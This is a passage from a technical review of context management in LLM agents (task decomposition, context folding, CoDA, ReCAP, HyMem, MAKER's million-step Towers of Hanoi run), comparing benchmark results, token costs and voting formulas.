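| GPT-4o, one-shot | 61% | 81 | 75.3% | 38.8 |
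| GPT-4o, Plan-and-Act | 48% | 59 | 81.4% | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o, TDP | 69% | 84 | 82.1% | 53.2 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, TDP got 73 questions right and left 15 unanswered, while ReAct got 72 right and left two unanswered. Li and colleagues emphasise accuracy on answered questions, where TDP led by 12 points, and write that the gains "are not driven by selective answering", but they appear to be. TDP gave far fewer wrong answers, which is valuable if a wrong answer is worse than none. Isolation had a similar effect on Xia's search agents, where many runs that would have given a doubtful answer ended without one.

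On ScienceWorld, ReAct was slightly ahead with DeepSeek-V3.2, and TDP was slightly ahead with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and differences of a few points on 100 tasks are probably noise. On these two benchmarks, TDP was clearly better than the one-shot planner, mostly better than Plan-and-Act, and about level with a plain step-wise agent that keeps a monolithic history.

### What the 82% saving measures

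According to the TDP paper's abstract, the system reduces token consumption by up to 82%. This figure is relative to Plan-and-Act and counts only output tokens, the text that the model writes. On HotpotQA, TDP wrote an average of 1,747 tokens per question with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1,362 with GPT-4o, about 82% fewer than Plan-and-Act with both models. On ScienceWorld, it wrote 5,061 tokens with DeepSeek-V3.2 (74.5% fewer) and 5,462 with GPT-4o (70.4% fewer).

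This saving is real, and node-local replanning is a plausible cause. The percentages imply that Plan-and-Act wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per HotpotQA question with DeepSeek-V3.2, presumably because it kept rewriting its plan for the whole task. But a shorter context mainly reduces input tokens, the text the model reads, and Li and colleagues don't report those. They also don't report token counts for ReAct, which has no separate plan or Supervisor and may well write less than TDP.

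How much TDP saves in reading depends on how often its roles read the same text. In the earlier example of 50 steps at 2,000 tokens each, five separate contexts cut the reading from 2,550,000 tokens to 550,000, but only if the model reads each context once per step. In TDP, both the Executor and the Supervisor read the local record at every step, which doubles the cost to 1,100,000. If Self-Revision also reads the whole history after each of the five subtasks, it adds

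$$20{,}000 + 40{,}000 + 60{,}000 + 80{,}000 + 100{,}000 = 300{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

The total is then 1,400,000, which is 45% less than the single record instead of 78% less. The peak context length is also back at 100,000 tokens.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares scoped contexts with a single history, using records of real agent sessions. It identifies which earlier model calls each call depended on, then replays every session as if each subtask had only the context it needed. This reduced input tokens by 8% in the shortest tasks and 33% in the longest, and cost by 2% and 30%. Longer tasks gained more because they contained more independent threads of work. Sessions with more than 100,000 tokens of context averaged 2.7 calls at each level of the dependency graph, compared with 1.3 for those with fewer than 25,000.

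These savings are well below the 78% in the invented example, where the five subtasks are equally long and independent. A replay only counts tokens, so it can't show whether the agent would have acted differently with less to read.

### The graph or the separate contexts?

Besides using different contexts, TDP differs from ReAct in having a graph of subtasks, a written plan for each one, and a second model call that checks progress after every action and gives advice. Any of these could explain why TDP met more of TravelPlanner's hard constraints. Li and colleagues did not test the system with any part removed.

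The most useful test would keep the graph, the Planner and the Supervisor but let every subtask read the full history. If the results stayed the same, the gain would have come from dividing the task, and the agent could have achieved it without handoffs. Other researchers have run experiments that separate the effect of dividing a task from the effect of isolating its parts, but TDP's results cannot show which one produced the gain. Wei nevertheless cites the 82% figure as validating the principle that isolating contexts improves efficiency.

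### Separate planners with a shared budget

*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also plans a trip's transport, accommodation, food and attractions separately, but under a shared budget. Each part handles its own requirements, such as room rules. When one part commits money, the system updates what the others can spend. If the combined plan breaks a shared limit, the system records that combination as a failure and requests new proposals.

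With DeepSeek-V3, Task-Decoupled Planning produced valid plans for 91.7% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation queries. Without the coordination, the rate fell to 75.6%, or 29 fewer valid plans. In the accommodation example, the coordination would have passed the increased flight cost to the hotel search.

Coordination explains only a small part of the gap between this result and TDP's single valid plan. Even without it, Yuan and colleagues' system did far better than TDP, probably because it was built for travel. It generates several candidates for each part, filters them by the requirements and ranks them with a scoring rule. Removing the ranking hurt its performance almost as much as removing the coordination.

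*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) divides the trip by day. A Coordinator gives each day a city and a suggested budget, and separate instances of the same model plan the days in parallel, each in its own context. An ordinary program records the money spent and the places chosen, and rejects any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a venue. If an instance reports that its assignment is impossible, the Coordinator changes the allocation.

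The table shows results on the 180 validation queries after Bui and colleagues removed parts of the system, which runs on the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Final pass | Plans over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% | 4.1% |
| Without the ledger | 43.2% | 12.5% |
| Without the Coordinator | 39.8% | 28.4% |

Removing the ledger also raised the share of cases with repeated restaurants from 7.7% to 34.1%, mostly because the day planners independently picked the same highly rated places. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make similar choices, and none has access to the others' choices.

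The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper's figures don't all agree. Another table gives a pass rate of 41.2% without the ledger. A third shows 71.2% of the full system's plans staying within budget, which is hard to reconcile with only 4.1% exceeding it.

Bui and colleagues also trained a single-history agent with the same model, training method and search tools. On five-day trips, it was within budget 98% of the time on day 1 but 42% on day 5, while the day planners' rate fell only from 99% to 91%. They attribute the single-history agent's decline to its growing record, which draws the model's attention away from the budget. But spending accumulates over a trip, so an agent that spends a little too much every day goes over the limit only near the end, even if it remembers the limit. The day planners also had a program to stop them from overspending.

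On the validation queries, the single-history agent produced valid plans 45.6% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across four training runs. The full system did better, at 52.8%, but the day planners without the ledger did no better, at 43.2%. Separate contexts therefore seem to have helped only when the planners could also see what the others had spent. Even then, isolation may have contributed less than the result suggests, because Bui and colleagues never gave the single-history agent a ledger.

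## Context folding and CoDA: one model working in separate contexts

An agent can open a temporary context when it reaches a subtask, do the work there and keep only the result, whereas in TDP it follows a graph drawn up in advance. Two research groups each trained a single model to use temporary contexts in this way. Both also trained comparison agents, which helps separate the effect of the contexts from the effect of the training.

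### Branch and return

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that Xia and colleagues tested as FoldAgent. The agent works in a main thread and has two extra tools. The "branch" tool takes an instruction for a subtask and opens a temporary context. The "return" tool takes a message about the outcome and closes that context. The program then removes the branch's steps from the history, which Sun and colleagues call folding.

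Suppose the agent opens a branch with its second action and returns with its fourth. Using the earlier notation, folding turns

$$(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3, a_4, o_4) \quad\text{into}\quad (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_4),$$

where $a_2$ is the call that opened the branch and $o_4$ carries the returned message. In one run on a search question, four branches reduced 107,000 tokens of work to 6,000 in the main thread.

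A branch starts with everything in the main thread, so it is less isolated than a subtask in TDP. On the trip to Santa Fe, a branch looking for a hotel would see the original request, including the dog, and the messages from earlier branches. But each branch returns only a message, so the hotel branch would not know about the hire car if the branch that chose it had left the car out of its message.

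Context folding only works well if the main thread stays short, because every branch reads it. Sun and colleagues therefore discourage heavy tool use in the main thread. Branches run one at a time and cannot open branches of their own. A version that ran several branches in parallel read more web pages (110 versus 80) but was no more accurate.

### Rewarding a good fold

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempted each question eight times, and training made the text of better-than-average attempts more likely. When only correct answers were rewarded, the agent learned folding poorly. It did too much work in the main thread and often stayed in a branch after finishing its subtask.

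Their version, FoldGRPO, adds three penalties:

- **Unfolded work:** once the main thread passes half the context limit, its text gets a penalty of −1, except in turns that open a branch.
- **Leaving the subtask:** if a small model, GPT-5-nano, judges that a branch did work outside its instruction, the whole branch gets −0.2.
- **Failed tool calls:** the turn containing the call gets −1.

For a token with penalty $Q$ in an attempt with reward $R$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the training signal is

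$$\hat{A} = \frac{\text{clip}(R + Q,\, 0,\, 1) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. If four of eight attempts are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Text in a correct attempt then gets +1, a branch that strayed from its subtask gets +0.6, and unfolded work gets −1. Text in a wrong attempt gets −1 with or without a penalty, so the penalties only distinguish good from bad folding in attempts that succeeded.

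The penalties changed the agent's behaviour. On BrowseComp-Plus, the main thread averaged 12,195 tokens before training, 22,285 after ordinary GRPO and 7,752 after FoldGRPO. The share of runs that finished within the context limit was 80.6% before training, 73.8% after ordinary GRPO and 93.5% after FoldGRPO.

### How much comes from folding?

Sun and colleagues tested the agents on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions and the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The folding agent could use up to 32,768 tokens per context and up to ten branches. The table compares it with monolithic agents and with an agent that summarised its history whenever the context was full, all using the same model.

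| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus, untrained | BrowseComp-Plus, trained | SWE-bench, untrained | SWE-bench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 32,768 | 28.6% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Monolithic | 327,680 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 57.4% |
| Summary when full | 32,768 | 38.6% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32,768 | 42.0% | 56.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32,768 | – | 62.0% | – | 58.0% |

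Without training, folding scored about 6 points lower than a long monolithic history on both benchmarks. With the same GRPO training, it scored 2.7 points (four questions) higher on BrowseComp-Plus and 1 point lower on SWE-bench. Adding the penalties raised its scores by 5.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.6 on SWE-bench. This left folding ahead of the long monolithic agent by 12 of 150 questions on BrowseComp-Plus and 3 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench. The paper's text gives the BrowseComp-Plus gain from the penalties as 7.7 points, which doesn't match its table.

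The folding agent therefore did about as well as the long monolithic agent, and probably better on search, while its peak context was a tenth as long. It also made almost twice as many tool calls on both benchmarks, much like the search agents in Xia's study.

Folding's advantage was clearest when Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one. The agent opened 32.6 branches on average for 50 questions, although it had trained with at most ten. But the questions were unrelated, so little information could be lost in the messages between contexts.

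*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta AI, reran the comparison with smaller models and the open-source version of FoldAgent. On BrowseComp-Plus, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and no training, folding raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 42.6% to 46.1% but lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's from 36.2% to 33.1%. After training, the smaller model scored 42.8% with folding, 41.5% with a monolithic history under the same limit and 42.7% with a monolithic history of up to 254,000 tokens. Training helped the folding agent more, but only enough to match the monolithic one. The outcome also depends on the model, as Xia's results for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 showed.

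### CoDA's planner and executor

CoDA also uses one model throughout, but the model works in two roles, planner and executor, and neither role sees the other's full context. This separation addresses two kinds of clutter that Liu and colleagues see in a single record, which they call "strategic context pollution" and "execution context redundancy". As the planner, the model reads the question and a list of earlier subtasks with their results, but never the raw documents. As the executor, it starts with only one subtask, searches, condenses what it finds and returns a short answer.

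The peak context length is then the longer of the planner's list and a single executor's context. If a question needs four searches that return 5,000 tokens each, a monolithic agent ends up with 20,000 tokens of documents. CoDA's executor reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and if each answer is 100 tokens, the planner's list reaches a few hundred.

Isolation makes the instruction more important. A CoDA executor given the subtask "find a hotel in Santa Fe" would have no information about the dog unless the planner had included it in the subtask.

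Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, as both planner and executor at once. All planner and executor text from one attempt gets the same reward, which rises with the accuracy of the final answer. There are bonuses for using the right format and for including the correct answer in the executor's condensed notes. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the answer, the agent learned to skip the search and answer directly, and its average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.19 instead of 0.50.

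Other projects train less of the system. According to *SearchSwarm* (2026), Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, trains only the main agent in its Agent Swarm and keeps the sub-agents' parameters fixed. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that training the whole system can make learning unstable, because training changes the agent's summaries, which in turn change what it reads later.

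On seven question-answering datasets, CoDA gave exactly the right answer 40.7% of the time on average, compared with 38.0% for AutoRefine, a trained agent of the same size with a single context. The gap was largest, at 8 points, on a dataset whose questions need several linked facts. Adding the two roles to another trained agent, Search-R1, raised its average from 31.2% to 37.5%. These comparisons are the paper's best evidence that the structure helps beyond the training, since both sides had reinforcement learning. Training also helped when the structure stayed the same, raising the two roles' F1 score from 0.42 with prompts alone to 0.50.

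But besides using separate contexts, CoDA has its planner split the question into parts. One question asked where Greyhound buses leave from in the home city of the company that produced *A Cosmic Christmas*. CoDA looked up the company (Nelvana), then its city (Toronto), then the bus station, and got the right answer. AutoRefine searched for everything at once and wrongly identified the company as Sony Pictures Animation. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to accumulated text, but AutoRefine made it after its first search, when little text had accumulated. A better first query would probably have prevented the error, whether the agent used one context or several.

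The test with growing contexts measures the effect of length more directly. Liu and colleagues raised the number of passages per search from 3 to 30, at about 200 tokens each. AutoRefine's F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.24, while CoDA's stayed stable. The two scored almost the same with three passages, so CoDA's advantage grew with the amount of text. AutoRefine may have done worse partly because it was not used to so many passages, if it trained on three per search as the main experiments suggest. But CoDA's executor also had to read all 30 passages, so CoDA probably did better because it started each search with a clean context.

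### ReCAP: putting the plan back

Both designs rely on short messages to carry whatever later work needs. Zhang, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that isolating subtasks fragments information, while a model working in a single long history loses track of its early plan. Their system, *ReCAP*, is unrelated to the similarly named training method mentioned earlier.

ReCAP keeps one context for the whole task. The model writes a complete list of subtasks and starts on the first, breaking any subtask too big for a single action into its own list. When a subtask ends, the program puts the parent's latest reasoning and remaining subtasks back at the end of the context, and the model revises the list. Once the history passes a set length, typically 64 rounds, the program deletes the oldest exchanges but always keeps the instructions and worked example at the start. Because the program restores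 the parent's plan after each subtask, the model can still use a plan after its original text has been deleted.

The main test was Robotouille, a simulated kitchen whose recipes need 10 to 82 actions. Every action finishes immediately in the synchronous version, but some take time in the asynchronous version, so an efficient agent chops the lettuce while the burger cooks. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates over ten recipes with ten runs each. ADaPT is an earlier method that gives subtasks separate contexts.

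| Version | ReCAP | Monolithic (ReAct) | Separate contexts (ADaPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 70% | 38% | 40% |
| Asynchronous | 53% | 24% | 14% |

The gains of 32 and 29 points over ReAct are large, and ReCAP also beat ReAct by 23 to 30 points on three of the synchronous recipes with each of five models. In one run where lettuce occupied the cutting board, ReAct got stuck in an endless loop of putting an onion on the pile and taking it off. ReCAP detected the loop when it returned to its plan, moved the lettuce and continued.

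ADaPT did no better than ReAct on synchronous recipes and worse on asynchronous ones, where subtasks overlap in time. Separate contexts work poorly when the agent has to interleave subtasks. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote this version of ADaPT, and a better-tuned one might do better.

ReCAP was never tested without putting the plan back, so it is unclear how much that step contributes. ReCAP also repeats the rules of the environment every ten model calls and gives the model hints after an invalid action. Bringing back only the names of the subtasks, without the reasoning, lowered success on one recipe from 80% to 55%. The reasoning may therefore help, but if each version had 20 runs, as percentages in multiples of five suggest, the difference could be chance.

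ReCAP scored 7 points higher than ReAct on a household game with shorter tasks, at about three times the cost. It did no better than ReAct on fact checking, where most tasks take fewer than ten actions.

### HyMem: structured messages and a separate memory

*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contexts separate and controls what passes between them. It needs no training. A planner holds the main context and can send a subtask to an executor, which uses tools, or to an isolated reasoning session for harder questions. Each returns a form with fixed fields. The executor's form contains its findings, evidence, sources, status and gaps, and the reasoning session's form contains a conclusion with supporting facts, sources, assumptions and a confidence score.

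The field where the executor reports gaps can be useful. In one case, the executor was asked for the date of the runner Tegla Loroupe's best 10,000-metre time. It found the time, 30:32.03, but reported that the date was missing. The planner then searched for the time itself and found the race.

HyMem also writes three memories, covering progress, current goals and lessons about the tools. The planner can ask to fold its history into these memories at any point. Rules force a fold after, for example, eight planner turns, ten tool calls or three failures in a row.

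Wang and colleagues justify the design by the share of a context that is relevant to planning,

$$\rho_t = \frac{|Z_t|}{|C_t|},$$

where $Z_t$ is the planning text, such as goals, verified facts and open questions, and $C_t$ is the whole context. In runs on GAIA, they found that this text thinned out as a monolithic history grew, and less so in HyMem.

Suppose the prompt takes 1,000 tokens, all relevant to planning, and each step adds 100 tokens of planning and 1,900 of tool output. Planning-relevant tokens make up 37% of the context after one step, 9.5% after ten and 5.9% after fifty. Most of the decline happens in the first ten steps, because the share never falls below 5%. The falling share can't by itself explain why agents keep getting worse over dozens of steps, so the amount of text or the record of failures must matter as well.

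The table gives average success rates on text-only GAIA questions and 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. THREAD is another method that gives subtasks their own contexts.

| Model and method | GAIA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, monolithic | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4, THREAD | 35.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4, HyMem | 66.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, monolithic | 11.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HyMem | 33.0% | 25.3% |

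With DeepSeek-V4, HyMem's gain on BrowseComp-Plus came mainly from the hardest third of the questions, where the success rate rose from 14% to 30%. On the easiest third, it did slightly worse than a monolithic history. With Qwen3-32B, it did worse than the monolithic history overall, mostly because the success rate on easy questions fell from 70% to 48%. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble following the instructions and filling in the forms reliably.

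Qwen3-32B's large gain on GAIA is hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V4 did all the auxiliary work in these runs, presumably including condensing search results and writing memories. HyMem requires more of this work than a monolithic agent does, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model for it.

The memories seem to matter at least as much as the separation. In a separate set of BrowseComp-Plus runs with DeepSeek-V4, the full system scored 63%, compared with 58% without the isolated reasoning and 54% without the memories, which is slightly below the monolithic agent. Bui and colleagues' day planners also gained nothing from separate contexts until they shared a ledger. THREAD's poor scores also support this, although Zhang and colleagues left THREAD out of their tests because they could not get it to work reliably.

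### Folds that an agent can reopen

A memory keeps only what the model wrote down, whereas several systems from late 2026 keep the folded text itself so that the agent can go back to it. *Folio* (2026) solved 66 of 75 tasks, compared with 54 for an agent that differed only in how it managed its context. Folio solved 14 tasks that the other agent failed and failed 2 that the other agent solved, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead was wider in the second half of the session, when it had folded the earlier tasks several times.

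*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports similar results for agents that repeatedly try to improve machine-learning models or GPU code. Folding old attempts into records that the agent could still open individually gave the best score in all six combinations of model and benchmark. Folding also helped a current model, GPT-6 Sol, whose code ran 2.34 times as fast as the reference with folding and 2.16 times as fast without it. Compaction was no better on average than dropping old attempts.

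These gains required no special training, so they are some of the cleanest evidence that folding itself can help. But they come from folds that lose nothing permanently. In Sun's design, the agent cannot reopen a branch, and without training it did worse than with a long history.

### Who decides when to open a context

The designs differ in who sets the boundaries and in what crosses them.

| Design | Who opens a context | What the new context starts with | What comes back |
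|---|---|---|---|
| Context folding | Trained model | The whole main thread and an instruction | A message in the model's own words |
| CoDA | Trained planner | One subtask | A short answer |
| ReCAP | Prompted model, within one shared context | The recent history | Everything still in the window, plus the parent's plan |
| HyMem | Prompted planner, with fixed rules for folding its own history | An instruction and tool notes; for reasoning sessions, also the memories and recent planning | A form with fixed fields |

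Models do not reliably make this decision well without training or detailed instructions. When Li, Cheng and colleagues gave the FoldAgent prompt to an untrained 9-billion-parameter model, it opened a branch in 2 of 1,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Almost all runs hit the 32,768-token limit, and the model solved 31.7% of the tasks. Training with FoldGRPO raised the solve rate to 43.3%, mostly by teaching the agent to finish before it reached the limit.

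For this model, a new prompt worked better than the training. It told the agent to split each repair into small branches, each with one checkable result, and to choose the next branch after reading the last report. With this prompt, the untrained model solved 49.5% of the tasks. Training the model with the same prompt lowered the rate to 45.2%, probably because the reward counted only runs that the agent had formally ended, while the final test also counted unfinished ones.

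Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave models a long document and only two tools, one to read part of it and one to start a copy of themselves on a subtask. Without training for this setup, GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models delegated only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read the whole document or passed the entire question to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 did better but delegated so much that a 100-question test cost over $300.

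Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, on worked examples of good delegation so that it didn't have to discover this by trial and error. For tasks where order doesn't matter, such as counting, the examples split the document in half repeatedly. For tasks that follow a changing value, each copy of the model reads the next part and passes on the running result. On documents over 40,000 tokens, the trained model, with 8,000 tokens per context, roughly matched GPT-5.4 reading the full text on a test of counting and comparing items.

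The trained model did worse than GPT-5.4 on a second benchmark, largely because of one task, finding the most common words in a text. Its copies combined their partial results in a way that discarded some information, and the score on that task fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000.

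## A million steps, one step per context

Sandlund's model copies lost information when they combined partial word counts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task where each context can pass on everything the next one needs, and gives every step its own context. The system, MAKER, made 1,048,575 consecutive moves without a mistake, using a small model with no built-in reasoning.

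### One move per call

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the best models of the time could usually write out the whole solution for up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

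The same models can write the few lines of code needed to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues withheld tools to see how many dependent steps a model can carry out itself.

In MAKER, each model call makes one move. The call reads three things besides the rules of the puzzle:

- **A fixed strategy:** if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.
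- **The previous move:** which disk moved, from which peg and to which.
- **The current state:** the position of all 20 disks, as three lists of numbers.

The model returns its move and the new position of every disk. The program copies both into the next prompt and drops the rest, including the model's reasoning. The chosen model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, wrote about 538 tokens per step in trials, so a monolithic history would have reached about 560 million tokens.

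### Voting until one answer leads by k

Short contexts alone would not have been enough. GPT-4.1-mini got 99.78% of single moves right, and at that rate the chance of getting every move right is $0.9978^{1{,}048{,}575}$, or about $10^{-1003}$. MAKER therefore asks the model for each move repeatedly until one answer has come up $k$ more times than any other.

To work out how much this helps, suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, it has received $k + j$ right ones, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability $p^{k+j}(1-p)^j$. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $(1-p)^{k+j}p^j$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever $j$ is. These are therefore the odds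 that the right answer wins. If $w = (1-p)/p$ stands for the odds that a single vote is wrong, then

$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + w^k}.$$

If errors on different steps are independent, the whole run of $s$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{run correct}) = \frac{1}{(1 + w^k)^s}.$$

With $p = 0.9978$ and 1,048,575 steps, a lead of two votes gives a 0.6% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 98.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error on a step about 450 times less likely, so the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

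### What the votes cost

On average, each vote increases the right answer's lead by $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes. If one call costs $c$, the whole run costs about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{2p-1}.$$

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of steps. They then calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of a perfect run, and what the run would cost.

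| Model | Error rate per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, low randomness | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, normal randomness | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen-3 | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
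| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | – | – |

The open-weight gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, although it made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B. They projected the $3,500 before the run, for about 3.2 million calls at roughly a tenth of a cent each.

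### Why longer subtasks become expensive

Now suppose that each call makes $m$ moves instead of one. Two responses count as the same vote only if they agree on every move. A response is entirely correct with probability $p^m$, and the most likely wrong answer, with one particular mistake, has probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. Together these make up a share $p^{m-1}$ of the responses. In this simplified model the others match nothing and are wasted, so the cost becomes

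$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

The cost grows exponentially with $m$, the number of moves per subtask. With GPT-4.1-mini's error rate and the same lead, subtasks of 10 moves cost 2% more than single moves, those of 1,000 moves cost 9 times as much, and those of 10,000 moves cost nearly 4 billion times as much.

The formula does not quite support Meyerson and colleagues' case for the smallest possible subtasks. Subtasks of 200 moves waste about a third of the responses, but they need fewer votes because a lead of two is then enough, and the total cost is within a few percent of that of single moves. However, the formula assumes that the model is as accurate on its 200th move as on its first, which the padding tests give reason to doubt. The experiments used only single moves, so they show that one step per context works, but not that it is the best size.

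### The run itself

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same step. Before the million-step run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. This makes it unlikely that the model repeatedly fails on many steps, but the test covered only one step in a hundred and could easily have missed a single such step.

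They also discarded suspicious responses, which they call red-flagging. A response had to stay under 750 tokens and give its answer in the exact format, with each disk from 1 to 20 appearing once. If it failed either check, the program asked the model again instead of repairing the answer. In the full run, about one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. In one long response, the model overlooked that disk 2 lay underneath disk 1, found three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the token limit. Discarding flagged responses hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

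One step still needed 18 votes. Some responses read a peg's list from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. They all moved disk 13 onto it but wrote the new positions in two different ways. Each vote covers both the move and the new state, so the wrong votes were split between two candidates and the right answer won.

### A handoff note that leaves nothing out

Between steps, MAKER passes on three short lists and the previous move. The next move depends on nothing else from the past, so the handoff note is complete, like the latest total in Sinha and colleagues' running sums. From the previous move, the model can also tell where it is in the task, which Min and colleagues' AppWorld agents had trouble working out from a summary. The longer a task is, the less each handoff can lose, so a task with a million handoffs can lose almost nothing at each one.

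The note also has only one correct wording. Two calls that make the right move write the same state, so the program can compare notes by exact matching, and the vote corrects errors in the note as well as in the move. Two good summaries of a web search would rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement can be wrong too.

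### A puzzle with a few hard steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the one-step method to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row holds $n$ red checkers, an empty cell and $n$ blue checkers, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. They again supplied the strategy, and the state is again short and complete. The table gives the share of 50 runs that solved the puzzle for each model and size.

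| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One step per call | One step, voting to a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

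With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 16-checker puzzle nearly every time but never solved the shorter 15-checker one, so length can't be why it failed. It failed because it got a few board positions wrong more than half the time. When the probability $p$ that a vote is right is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. If 40% of votes are right, requiring a lead of 3 votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 10 gives it less than 2% of the time.

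Most of the errors were in the handoff note. The models usually chose the right move, but o4-mini left out a checker when it copied a long block of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 added one. Even a short, complete state can be hard for a model to write down. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, like the Hanoi disks, but did not try it.

Their comparison is a little unfair to MAKER because it leaves out red-flagging. They doubt that red flags would catch mistakes a model makes consistently. But a missing or extra checker gives the board the wrong length, which a program can detect by counting, much as Meyerson and colleagues' program checked that all 20 disks were present.

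LEAD, the paper's own method, gives the model slightly more context. It first asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves in a row, starting from the current state and from the one before it, and LEAD takes a vote on the move in question. On GPT-5.2's hardest step with 15 checkers, the model was right 50% of the time when it started at that step and every time when it started two moves earlier. With 13 checkers, LEAD raised o4-mini's token use from 1.5 million to 7 million per run.

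Pushkin and Abbé also tested looser scoping, where the model chooses how many moves to make before restarting from the current state. One step per call generally did better, though not for GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles. The best subtask size therefore depends on the model and can be more than one step.

### Tasks without a given strategy or a visible state

Both puzzles came with a strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, says the system executes "a known plan". A research question or the trip to Santa Fe has no such plan, because the agent learns what to do next from the results of earlier steps.

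Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting the model plan. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, and other calls voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system correctly answered every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication still has one correct answer, and the question contains everything the model needs.

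In many tasks, the agent also can't see the full state. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in engineering software, treats its tasks as partially observable because the agent gets only a screenshot or some terminal output at each turn. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that missed a "permission denied" error and kept issuing commands as if the earlier one had worked. A handoff note from that agent would have described files that did not exist, and any number of later calls given the same note could have all produced the same wrong next step.

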